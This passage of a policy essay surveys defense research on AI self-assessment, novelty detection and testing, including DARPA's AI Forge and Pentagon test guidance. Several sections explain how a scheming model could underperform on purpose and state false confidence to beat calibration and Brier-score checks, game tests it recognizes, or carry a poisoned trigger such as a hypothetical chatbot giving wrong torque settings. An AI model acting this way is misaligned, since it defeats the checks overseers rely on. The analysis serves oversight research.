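Testers can bring d close to zero by letting the agent work in real use, then checking 10,000 of its finished tasks picked at random. The agent could not behave well on just those tasks, because testers would choose them only after it had done the work. If they found 200 bad results, the 3.2% bound would apply to the agent's ordinary work, whatever its aims. But testers might miss subtle sabotage. The bound would also cover only the conditions they had sampled, so an agent that worked honestly in peacetime but planned to misbehave in a war would show no sign of this in the checks until the war began.

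## Machines that judge their own competence

Soldiers often use equipment in untested conditions, where no guarantee applies. A system that could warn them when it was unreliable would at least let them take over in time. DARPA has funded research on such warnings since 2019, mostly for robots and vehicles, and newer studies examine whether language models can give them.

### What DARPA asked for

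DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a program to develop systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to the people working with them. Changes in weather or lighting can make a system less competent with no sign to the operator, who then has to supervise everything or risk trusting the system too much.

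Jiangying Zhou, the program's manager, gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One reports 90% accuracy in telling people from objects over more than 1,000 attempts, and the other reports 99% accuracy over fewer than 100. The number of attempts matters because accuracy measured over only a few can overstate true accuracy. A car with one mistake in 100 attempts could plausibly have a true accuracy as low as 94.5%, the bottom of a 95% confidence interval, which would still make it the better choice. A car with no mistakes in ten attempts could have a true accuracy as low as 69%.

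DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* asked teams to give a system a memory of the conditions it had met, and to summarize its behavior as strategies, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". The system would combine the two into statements a person could understand. The teams would do three years of research, then spend a year demonstrating the results on military platforms. SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems shared contracts worth $20.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. DARPA's *CAML* now lists the program as complete.

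### Separating noise from ignorance

A model's prediction may be uncertain because the data are noisy, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to read, or because the model's training included nothing similar. More training data would reduce the second kind of uncertainty but not the first, so an operator who knows the cause can decide whether to get a better camera or hand the task to a person.

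A common way to tell them apart is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. Each model i gives an estimate μᵢ and its own variance σᵢ², a measure of how far off it expects to be. The total variance is then

(average of the σᵢ²) + (variance of the μᵢ),

where the first term measures noise and the second measures ignorance.

Suppose three networks estimate the distance to an obstacle. At dusk, all three estimate 10 meters with a variance of 4. The total variance is 4 from noise plus 0 from disagreement between the networks, so all the uncertainty comes from noise. In snow, which was missing from their training, they estimate 6, 10 and 14 meters, each with a variance of 1. The total is now 1 from noise plus 10.7 from disagreement, so most of the uncertainty comes from the networks' ignorance. Any one of the networks alone would have seemed more reliable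 in the snow than at dusk, because its own variance was lower.

DARPA funded research on using uncertainty estimates to assess competency, including *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022). But several models can make the same mistake. Classifiers trained on the reenactment photographs in the earlier example would all confidently label a soldier with the patch as a civilian.

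### Checking confidence against results

A system has well-calibrated confidence if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90%. To measure this, testers sort its predictions into bands by reported confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|,

where N is the number of predictions, n_b the number in band b, p̄_b the average confidence in that band and ȳ_b the share that turned out right. Suppose a classifier reports 90% confidence on 50 photographs and gets 40 right, then reports 60% on another 50 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

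A system can have a low calibration error without its confidence being useful. A classifier that is right 70% of the time could report 70% for every photograph and have no calibration error, but an operator would learn nothing about which photographs to check. Testers therefore also calculate ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that the system gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

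Conformal prediction turns imperfect confidence into a guarantee. Instead of one answer, the system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The tester takes n examples with known answers and gives each a score, s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right answer). The threshold q is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input x, the prediction set is

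C(x) = {every answer y for which 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q}.

With nine photographs and α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80, then q is the eighth score, 0.60, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.40. If the classifier gives a photograph a 97% probability of showing a soldier, the set is {soldier}. If it gives 55% to soldier and 45% to civilian, the set contains both labels, so the operator knows that a person should look at the photograph.

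The set contains the right label at least 80% of the time on average, however poor the model's probabilities are. Poor probabilities only make the sets larger or less informative. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) cites work that applies the method to language models answering multiple-choice questions. But like the earlier error bounds, the guarantee depends on new inputs resembling the test examples, so it may fail in unfamiliar conditions, where the military most needs it.

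### Cars and robots that predict their own failures

One of CAML's experiments used a simulated self-driving car that had to steer away from any obstacle within 8 meters. In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) describe how their team at BAE Systems generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and night, and trained a network on half of them to estimate distances. The team then built separate models that learned which conditions went with good or bad estimates.

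The separate models also predicted the network's "strategy", meaning a group of similar internal activation patterns. If a dark scene produced a pattern normally seen in sunshine, that would suggest the network was handling the scene wrongly.

BAE reported that its system identified over 95% of the conditions that affected competence and correctly predicted the network's strategy in 90% of trials. The system's performance estimates scored 80% with only a few combinations of conditions and 99% with all the available detail. But BAE measured the network's competence on its training images, where networks usually do better than on new ones. BAE also gave no results for conditions the simulator had never produced.

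Another DARPA-funded experiment tested whether a robot should reassess its competence during a task. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) had a simulated robot deliver cargo to one of three places across ground with craters and dust. Before setting out, the robot simulated each trip and chose the place where it was most likely to succeed. On the way, it compared its observations with its predictions using a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed.

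Suppose the robot predicted a 70% chance of seeing no craters, 20% of seeing one, 7% of seeing two and 3% of seeing three. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.03, which is below the cutoff of 0.05, so the robot runs its simulations again and may choose another destination.

Each version of the robot attempted 100 deliveries in each setting. When the obstacles moved partway through, the robot that reassessed itself made significantly more deliveries than the one that assessed itself only at the start. When the obstacles stayed still, there was no difference. The robot had an unusual advantage, because its model of the world was a copy of the simulator that lacked only the new obstacles. A real robot's predictions would be worse, and it might be surprised too often or not often enough.

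People also have to use the reports well. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot past craters, either steering it themselves or letting it drive. The paper lists no defense funder, but it tests the idea behind CAML. The robot rated its confidence from "very bad" to "very good" after 100 simulated runs, using a framework that *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes in detail. Teams failed significantly less often with these reports than with none. However, some participants received random ratings, and people tended to follow the rating whether or not it was accurate.

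### Noticing that the rules have changed

DARPA's other program on this subject, SAIL-ON, aimed to build systems that notice and adapt to new situations. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) defines these as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions" about agents, the environment or how they interact. One of its examples is a poker game in which sevens suddenly become wild. Researchers had usually tested their systems on surprises they had invented themselves, so DARPA had some teams create the surprises and others build systems to face them. The program began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020).

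*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the evaluations, which used the board game Monopoly. In each trial, the team's program played 100 games against three standard opponents. At some point the evaluators changed something about the game, and the change stayed in place for the remaining games. The team did not know what changes to expect, and a detection counted only if the program had raised no false alarm before the change.

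The program won 76% of games before any change and was the best in the evaluation on most measures. It detected about 90% of the easier changes, such as those to rents, but only 32% of the harder changes to the layout of the board. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had built it to track a list of quantities such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, which may be why it detected some changes more easily than others.

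Noticing a change was quite different from coping with it. The program won 82% of its games after the hardest layout changes, although it usually had not detected those changes. It detected 48% of the hardest changes that added new kinds of property or action, but won only 29% of its games after them. A system that warns its operator would therefore be valuable even if it could not adapt.

A military test scenario in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) rewards that kind of caution. An agent scores 1 for destroying the target and 0.5 for aborting the mission, provided there are no friendly casualties in either case. If a failed attack scores 0, an agent with a probability p of success has an expected score of p if it attacks and 0.5 if it aborts. It should therefore abort whenever p is below 0.5, which requires a good estimate of p.

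### What language models know about their own abilities

Language models usually make poor estimates of their own competence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to predict, before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks, whether they would solve it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

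In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in a row, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average $0.50 per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 stayed just as overconfident and earned roughly nothing. The models mostly made sensible decisions given their estimates of success, so the poor results came from inaccurate estimates.

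Experience during a long task did not reliably improve models' predictions of their own success either. When Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to update their predictions after each step of a software repair, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than at the start.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, found that small models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of tasks, and larger models on difficult ones.

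For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study funded by DARPA's expMath program, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each one before attempting it. The researchers then removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear answer, which left 87. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

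| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved | Contribution to calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.230 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.124 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.107 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.041 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

Each contribution is the gap between the stated chance and the share solved, multiplied by that band's share of the problems. The unrounded contributions add up to a calibration error of 0.513.

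The model's confidence estimates were more useful for ranking problems than for predicting how often it would succeed. It solved four of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. The ROC-AUC was 0.714, but with only nine successes the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9. The model also chose the problems itself, so the study can't show whether it would recognize a hopeless one.

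### Why a scheming model could pass these tests

Honest self-assessment would make human oversight much easier, because people could concentrate on the work that a model was unsure about. But the language-model experiments used whatever estimate the model stated. Barkan et al. and Khaitan et al. tested for mistaken estimates, not deliberately false ones.

Calibration tests may not expose a false estimate. Suppose a scheming model could solve 80 of 100 tasks but would benefit if its developers underrated it. It could state a 30% chance of success on every task and then solve only 30, which would give it a calibration error of zero.

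The Brier score, a stricter measure, has the same weakness. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of success is p and the model predicts q, its expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). An honest model does best by setting q equal to p. But a model that can fail on purpose also controls p, so it can predict 0, fail every time and get a perfect score of 0.

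Outsiders may not notice either, just as the auditors in Jordan Taylor and colleagues' study missed the models that did badly on purpose. Operators who follow a robot's rating even when it is random would probably also believe a false one.

Conformal prediction uses probabilities that the model produces, though it does not ask the model for a statement about its competence. A scheming model could give good probabilities while testers set the threshold and misleading ones afterward. If d is the distance between the distributions of test inputs and real inputs, as in the earlier error bounds, the guarantee falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − d. With d at 0.9, an 80% guarantee falls below zero and so guarantees nothing.

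Other methods do not need the model's word at all.

- Disagreement among several models can reveal that one of them is behaving oddly. It would fail if they had all learned to scheme, which is possible if their training was similar.
- BAE's separate models predict performance from conditions and past results. If a model hid its abilities while testers collected those results, the predictions would be wrong too. The check on internal strategies is more promising, because a model that switched from honest work to sabotage might show an unfamiliar activation pattern, but Planer and Sierchio did not test this.
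- A surprise index compares predictions with what happens in the world. It might catch a robot that left its route, but not a report with a subtle lie in it.
- *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a way to judge an agent in a combat video game from models that it built up during training, such as its estimates of how well it is doing. This avoids asking the agent anything, but it assumes that those internal estimates concern the task its developers set.

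Better self-knowledge could also make a scheming model more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict its own failures is more useful to an attacker. They think models' poor self-knowledge currently limits several misalignment risks, but that this self-knowledge could improve quickly. Through AI Forge, DARPA now asks for models that give "verifiable evidence of their own uncertainty" and defer to people when circumstances change. AI Quantified is trying to develop predictions that come from outside the model, which could give overseers similar information without training the model to know when it would fail.

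## DARPA's move from AI Forward to AI Forge

In June 2026 DARPA published a list of research challenges that includes several problems from alignment research, such as agents whose learned goals differ from what their operators want. The programs described so far dealt mostly with attackers, honest mistakes and unfamiliar conditions, so this is a change in what defense agencies say they want to study.

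### From trustworthiness to a White House instruction

In 2023 DARPA started AI Forward, an initiative with workshops on trustworthy AI. It followed AI Next, a campaign on which the agency had spent more than $2 billion since 2018, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. About 70% of DARPA's programs were using AI when AI Forward began. The initiative's stated theme was that systems should operate reliably and interact appropriately with people. DARPA also hoped for machines that could reason about context and work as partners.

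The aim of trustworthiness covers problems that need very different research, such as systems that fail in fog and systems that deceive their operators. AI Quantified, which DARPA opened to proposals in 2024, fits this aim well but deals only with predicting performance.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, working with NIST's center and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the research at US universities. The resulting program is AI Forge. In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on specific problems. Universities will do the research, but neither DARPA nor NSF lists them among the meeting's participants.

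Matthew Marge, who manages the program, argues in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026) that companies optimize for speed and usefulness, that national security needs "verifiable trust under fire", and that the market will not close the gap. This is convincing for problems that few civilian customers have, such as needing an agent that can work with secret and unclassified data without mixing them. It is less convincing for misalignment, which also worries the companies. Anthropic, for example, ran the sleeper-agent studies itself. On misalignment, AI Forge's main contribution may be to give university researchers access to frontier models and enough computing power to study them.

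### What the June challenges cover

DARPA set 15 challenges, five for each of the three subjects.

In interpretability, DARPA wants methods that identify causes. Most current methods find correlations, such as an activation that is high whenever the earlier classifier mislabels a soldier with the patch as a civilian. To test for a cause, researchers could set that activation to zero and see whether the classifier gives the right label. Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents was also correlational, because it did not establish what made the models misbehave.

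DARPA also wants to trace an agent's odd behavior back to the training process that produced it, which would be useful against misalignment because the method would apply even without an attacker. Another challenge is to produce explanations automatically, though DARPA warns that a fluent but false explanation could become "a vector for deception". The last challenge is to evaluate AI systems that do science better than human experts. This is a case of what both DARPA and alignment researchers call scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check.

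Most of the direct references to alignment appear under "control", which DARPA defines as building AI that reliably carries out human intent. The challenges cover the model itself, limits on what an agent may do, ways for people to intervene, and testing before deployment.

DARPA attributes many AI failures to two faults in how a model learns its goals. In goal misspecification, the developers reward the wrong thing, as with the earlier agent that learned to avoid officers' questions. In goal misgeneralization, the model does well in training but learns something that only happens to match the intended goal there. For example, a supply robot trained at bases where the depot is always at the end of the main road might learn to drive to the end of the road. At a base with the depot beside the gate, it would drive past the depot and leave the supplies in the wrong place.

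DARPA describes goal misgeneralization more loosely, as a learned ability that works in training and fails badly in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually mean a model that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal, as the robot does. DARPA's proposed remedy is a model that recognizes the limits of its competence and asks a person for guidance. That would help a robot that had never driven on snow, but not the robot that drives to the end of the road, because it has no uncertainty that would prompt it to ask.

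DARPA comes closest to addressing concerns about scheming when it discusses how to contain agents. It asks researchers to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy, and gives "internal misalignment" as one cause, meaning that the agent's learned goals have diverged from the operator's intent. Like the monitor that checks whether an aircraft is still on the runway, a limit on what an agent can do works regardless of the agent's goals.

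DARPA also accepts that capable agents can recognize a test and game it. It wants tests that change conditions suddenly, look for deception and "goal drift", and estimate the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance. The earlier agent that examined camera footage took neat batches as a sign of a test. Testers could give it similar footage both in neat batches and in an irregular stream with gaps. If it mislabeled 2% of soldiers in the batches and 12% in the stream, it might be responding to the signs of a test. But gaps in the footage might confuse any system, so the testers would need to run an agent they trusted on both versions for comparison. A more perceptive agent might also work out that the irregular stream was a test.

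The robustness challenges deal with attacks, starting with data poisoning, which is behind many trojans. DARPA thinks nobody can guarantee that training data collected from the whole internet is clean, and notes that a small number of planted files can be enough to create a backdoor, however large the collection is. Suppose 300 files are enough. They would make up 0.03% of a million files but only 0.00003% of a billion, and an inspector who checked 10,000 of the billion at random would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing even one. DARPA therefore asks for ways to limit the influence of any part of the data, and for tests that detect a backdoor's effects when nobody can find the files. Such tests might also detect misalignment that no attacker caused.

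Learning during deployment is another robustness challenge, and it could make misalignment harder to rule out. DARPA holds that military systems should keep learning while in use because the benefits outweigh the risks. An agent could then pass every test and acquire a new aim later. DARPA is mainly concerned about an adversary who slowly feeds the system bad data, but a system could also drift without an adversary.

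### The second list

The agencies planned to revise the challenges every six months. By late November 2026 GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, had posted a second list with nine challenges and a fourth subject, AI assurance.

| Subject | June 2026 | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 challenges | Predict failures as they emerge; establish what caused them |
| Control | 5 challenges | Keep agents within authorized bounds; check that people can still steer them when objectives change; control automated research |
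| Adversarial robustness | 5 challenges | Withstand attackers who adapt; keep working after a compromise |
| Assurance | None | Verify scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise; keep the case for trusting a system up to date |

The assurance heading mostly regroups older material. In June, the question of how to check science that exceeds human expertise appeared under interpretability, and evidence for trusting a system appeared under control. Keeping that evidence up to date resembles the "continual assurance" that DARPA wanted from Assured Autonomy in 2017.

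The challenge on automated research is a bigger change. In June DARPA mentioned an AI scientist that goes rogue only as one example of why agents need containing. By August Marge was listing "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help improve AI, as a feature of two models released that February. A misaligned model that did AI research could influence how its developers train later models, so alignment researchers have particular reason to want this work. But the challenge covers research and experimentation in general, so a team could answer it with a chemistry project.

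AI agents have already acted in ways outsiders would consider unauthorized. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026.

None of the nine titles mentions misalignment or deception, but the 15 titles in June did not either. In June, the alignment language was in the descriptions below the titles.

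### How the program chooses projects

The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the competition, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one five-page proposal per round, on a single challenge. A governing council led by DARPA and NSF invites some teams to pitch and then picks the winners. Projects last 12 months, with a budget of up to $1.5 million each in the first round. The companies contribute credits for using their models, and the agencies supply problems and data. Besides DARPA and NSF, the sponsors include IARPA, the CDAO and US Cyber Command.

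Sandia, the Johns Hopkins laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, all members of TrojAI's independent testing group, cannot join AI Forge projects because the rules exclude national laboratories, federally funded research centers and similar institutions. That would not stop DARPA from hiring them separately as testers, and Marge includes test infrastructure in the program's plan. But the steps GovSignals lists end with a demonstration to the council. A team claiming to detect misaligned goals would need a harder test than a demonstration, on models whose training it did not know.

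In late August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. As of December, neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have publicly named a first-round winner. Universities may choose any challenge, so nobody can yet tell whether the program will fund work on misaligned goals or mostly work on attackers and reliability.

The schedule could also affect which problems teams attempt. In 12 months, a team could train and test a set of models like the 60 in the experiment proposed earlier, but it would have little time to try again if the training did not produce enough misaligned models.

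### The part played by NIST's center

DARPA and NSF lead AI Forge, and NIST's center advises on it as a close collaborator. The center could contribute its experience testing frontier models and its existing agreements with their developers. Its research blog also covers agents that cheat on evaluations.

The center's own mandate fits misalignment less well. NIST tells the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" in its evaluations for national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Its work on backdoors concerns foreign adversaries' systems. An American model that learned to behave well only during tests would not clearly fall under either category. AI Forge therefore connects the center to a problem that its mandate doesn't mention.

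In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a report in The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a new task force on AI strategy that is due to give the president recommendations on oversight by about 1 February 2027, which could change the center's duties again.

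### Alignment, or obedience to operators

The case for calling this alignment research is fairly strong. DARPA names misaligned goals as a danger that can arise without an attacker, and it wants tests that a deceptive agent cannot game. NSF describes the control work as groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where many alignment researchers write, welcomes the program as a way to get alignment research into government and military use.

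DARPA's descriptions usually set "operator intent" as the standard for AI systems in war, where AI acts faster than people can supervise it. AI safety researchers usually define control by the harm it prevents. A skeptic would point out that if the operator wants to do harm, a system that follows the operator's intent more reliably is more dangerous.

If an officer ordered the agent that examines camera footage to report a hospital as a command post and the agent refused, it would be departing from operator intent. A monitor that looked only for such departures would flag the refusal just as it would flag sabotage. None of the 15 challenges covers how a system should respond to an unlawful order.

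This omission has a reasonable defense. Armed forces already have laws and courts for unlawful orders, and a model that overruled officers on its own judgment would be hard to tell apart from a misaligned one. One of the interpretability challenges also calls for verifiable records of how people and systems interact, so that someone can assign responsibility after a failure. A record of the agent's actions could also preserve the officer's orders, though an investigator outside the chain of command would need to be able to read it.

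The two readings therefore disagree more about how the research will be used than about the research itself. A method that reveals when an agent's goals have diverged from its operator's would work for a hospital or an army, and teams must normally release their results under permissive open-source licenses, so civilian researchers could use it too. The military purpose matters more to the research itself when safety takes time. DARPA wants models that stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high, but also wants people to be able to correct an agent without disrupting fast-moving operations. If an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and asks for guidance on 5% of them, an officer who spends three minutes on each question spends five hours answering. If commanders cut the rate to 1%, the officer spends one hour, and the agent decides 80 more cases by itself.

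## How the Pentagon tests generative AI

Research on AI assurance protects soldiers only if the people who buy and field AI systems use it, and some of it has reached them. Since 2023 the Pentagon has written test guidance for AI, paid for trials of language models and asked companies to build a common testing system. But the guidance contains very little about hidden behavior, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut most of the civilian staff of the office that independently checks its tests.

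### From Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima inside CDAO to study generative AI, especially large language models. Radha Plumb, then head of CDAO, told DefenseScoop and other outlets that over 12 months the task force examined hundreds of tasks that AI might speed up and sorted them into 15 areas. These included military work, such as command and control, and office work, such as managing money and health records.

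CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists several problems that limit where the Pentagon should use generative AI, including hallucinations (plausible but false statements), security weaknesses and "limited test and evaluation techniques". The task force wanted to place test teams inside pilot projects, where they could find problems while developers still had time to fix them. Most of its other advice concerned obstacles to adoption, such as a shortage of computing power and purchasing rules written for hardware.

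The task force also advised the Pentagon to rely on commercial research and to pay for its own only where commercial products fall short for military tasks. That works for hallucinations, which bother every customer. But few civilian customers would pay to remove a trojan planted by a foreign intelligence service, so under the task force's rule the Pentagon should pay for research on trojans.

Task Force Lima closed in December 2024. CDAO replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which CDAO runs with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. The cell started with $100 million, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. It is meant to speed up the use of AI tools, including frontier models, across the department, and it took its first pilot projects from the task force's list.

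In mid-2025 CDAO signed contracts with four developers of frontier models. CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary, but that August the Pentagon moved it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's office also oversees developmental testing, which takes place before a system is ready for the field. One official therefore became responsible both for spreading AI quickly and for the policy on its early tests. This might involve testers sooner, but it also makes an independent check on later tests more important.

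GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, at first with a version of Google's Gemini. Rare faults matter more on a site with a million users. If each of them asked five questions a week, and one answer in 100,000 was dangerously wrong, the site would give 50 dangerous answers every week. A trial in which 200 testers asked 20 questions each would have only about a 4% chance of producing at least one.

### Trials with doctors and hired testers

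CDAO hired Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training and testing AI, for its work on language models. Language models are harder to test than image classifiers, which can be checked against the right label for each photograph. A language model can give several different answers that are all accurate, and a small change of wording can change what an answer means. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Scale AI planned to have defense staff write prompts and good responses, then put them through several layers of review. The resulting "holdout" sets would be kept out of training so that a model could not do well by memorizing them.

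CDAO also tried crowdsourced red-teaming. In one exercise in spring 2024, it paid a bounty for findings, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The next exercise, with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, tested three popular language models on summarizing doctors' notes and answering requests for medical advice.

More than 200 volunteers took part in the pilot, including doctors and healthcare analysts from the military health system. They used invented patients to protect real patients' privacy. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, some related to patients' demographics (DefenseScoop, *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases'*, 2025). The Pentagon did not name the models or describe the biases in detail.

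It is hard to judge how serious the 800 findings are. They come to about four per person, but calculating a failure rate requires the number of conversations, and some findings may describe the same fault. The exercise is better evidence that medical staff can find problems that matter in their own work. For example, a doctor might describe a patient with chest pain twice, changing only the patient's sex, and notice that the chatbot treats the pain as less urgent the second time. CDAO planned to turn the findings into datasets for testing future products and to write a guide to help other parts of the Pentagon run similar exercises.

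This kind of red-teaming finds faults that ordinary questions can bring out, but it would find a trojan only if someone happened to type the trigger.

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025), which does research for the Defense Department, studied how to build a test harness (software that runs the same tests on many models and records the results). Building one for a standard classifier of radio signals was fairly straightforward because good open-source tools already existed. The center concluded that building one for generative AI needed more research.

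### Following a chatbot through the guidance

Pentagon testers now have several guidance documents. In May 2024, CDAO published four frameworks, which cover the AI model, the system around it, the people who use it and its use in operations (CDAO, 2024). DOT&E's manual, which sets out responsibilities and procedures for operational testing of AI and autonomous systems, took effect that December (Department of Defense, 2024). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing earlier in a system's development.

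Suppose an Army helicopter unit wants a chatbot that answers mechanics' questions from the maintenance manuals.

Testers would start with the language model alone. They might collect 1,000 questions that expert mechanics have answered and keep them from the developer. If the model gets 940 right, its true accuracy on such questions is probably between 92.5% and 95.5%. The guidebook warns that small changes to an input can change a model's output, so the testers should also reword the questions. If the model then gets only 880 right, its 88% score falls short of a 92% requirement that it had seemed to meet.

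Testers next evaluate the whole system, in which the model searches a library of manuals, runs on the unit's network and shows each mechanic only what they may see. The model might correctly read a torque setting from a manual that the Army replaced last year, an error that no test of the model alone would reveal. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center admitted that its proposed harness did not distinguish a language model from the system built around it, and recommended that future work test them separately.

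The third level is the human team. The guidebook calls for tests of "calibrated trust", meaning that people rely on a system about as much as it deserves. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 6% of the time and the mechanics catch half of those errors, which leaves 3%. They also wrongly reject 2% of its correct answers, which adds 1.9 percentage points, so the team is wrong 4.9% of the time. If mechanics with only the manuals are wrong 5% of the time, the chatbot has hardly improved their accuracy, although it may save them time.

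Finally, soldiers would use the chatbot in realistic conditions, perhaps at night with a poor connection and an aircraft due to leave in an hour. Testers would check whether the unit gets more helicopters safely into the air. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page, which links to the four frameworks, also covers whether a team has tools for monitoring a system after it enters service and clear signs of when to retire it.

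The unit might not have to do all of this. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that the Pentagon's test policies are mandatory but its test guidance is generally optional. The law requires DOT&E to approve operational test plans for major weapons programs, but a maintenance chatbot would not count as one. A commander could use the whole set of documents, but one in a hurry could probably skip much of it.

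This guidance clearly draws on some of the research described earlier. The guidebook has a section on formal methods, the techniques used for the proofs about taxiing aircraft, and a diagram of run-time assurance, the approach used for those aircraft's monitors. It also calls for testers to join a project early, which was the point of Frola and Miller's 1984 estimate about safety decisions. But its first release leaves the problems specific to generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later releases. Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards, and could teach it to hide things from its overseers.

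### Where hidden behavior would slip through

CDAO's questions for test teams do not cover hidden behavior or models that act differently when tested. The guidebook's summary comes closer, since it includes "emergent behavior" among the subjects for testing and says that a model's output depends in complex ways on its training data. Either point could lead a tester to look for a trojan or a misaligned goal, but neither includes a method for finding one. The summary uses the word "alignment" to mean that a system's design fits its users' needs. The announcement of the medical pilot used it in a similar way, for products that perform as expected.

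Suppose an attacker has poisoned the maintenance chatbot to give too low a torque setting for one bolt whenever a question includes a tail number from one squadron. None of the 1,000 questions in the model test has a tail number, so the score stays at 94%. The system and human-team tests would miss the trojan for the same reason. The operational test would reveal it only if that squadron took part and asked about that bolt, and someone checked the answer.

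A flaw from ordinary training could be easier to catch. For example, a model rewarded for answers that mechanics rate highly might learn that they prefer confident answers and stop admitting doubt. A good test of calibrated trust would probably expose this, because mechanics would believe too many wrong answers. Tests that follow the guidance can therefore catch some misalignment, even though the guidance doesn't mention it.

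The same test would fail if the chatbot hid its doubts only when it judged that nobody would check. Monitoring it in service would then be the best chance of catching this. Random checks of finished work, described earlier for the scheming agent, work well for torque settings because the right answers are in the manuals. They would work less well for a chatbot that advises on tactics.

### The cut to the independent testers

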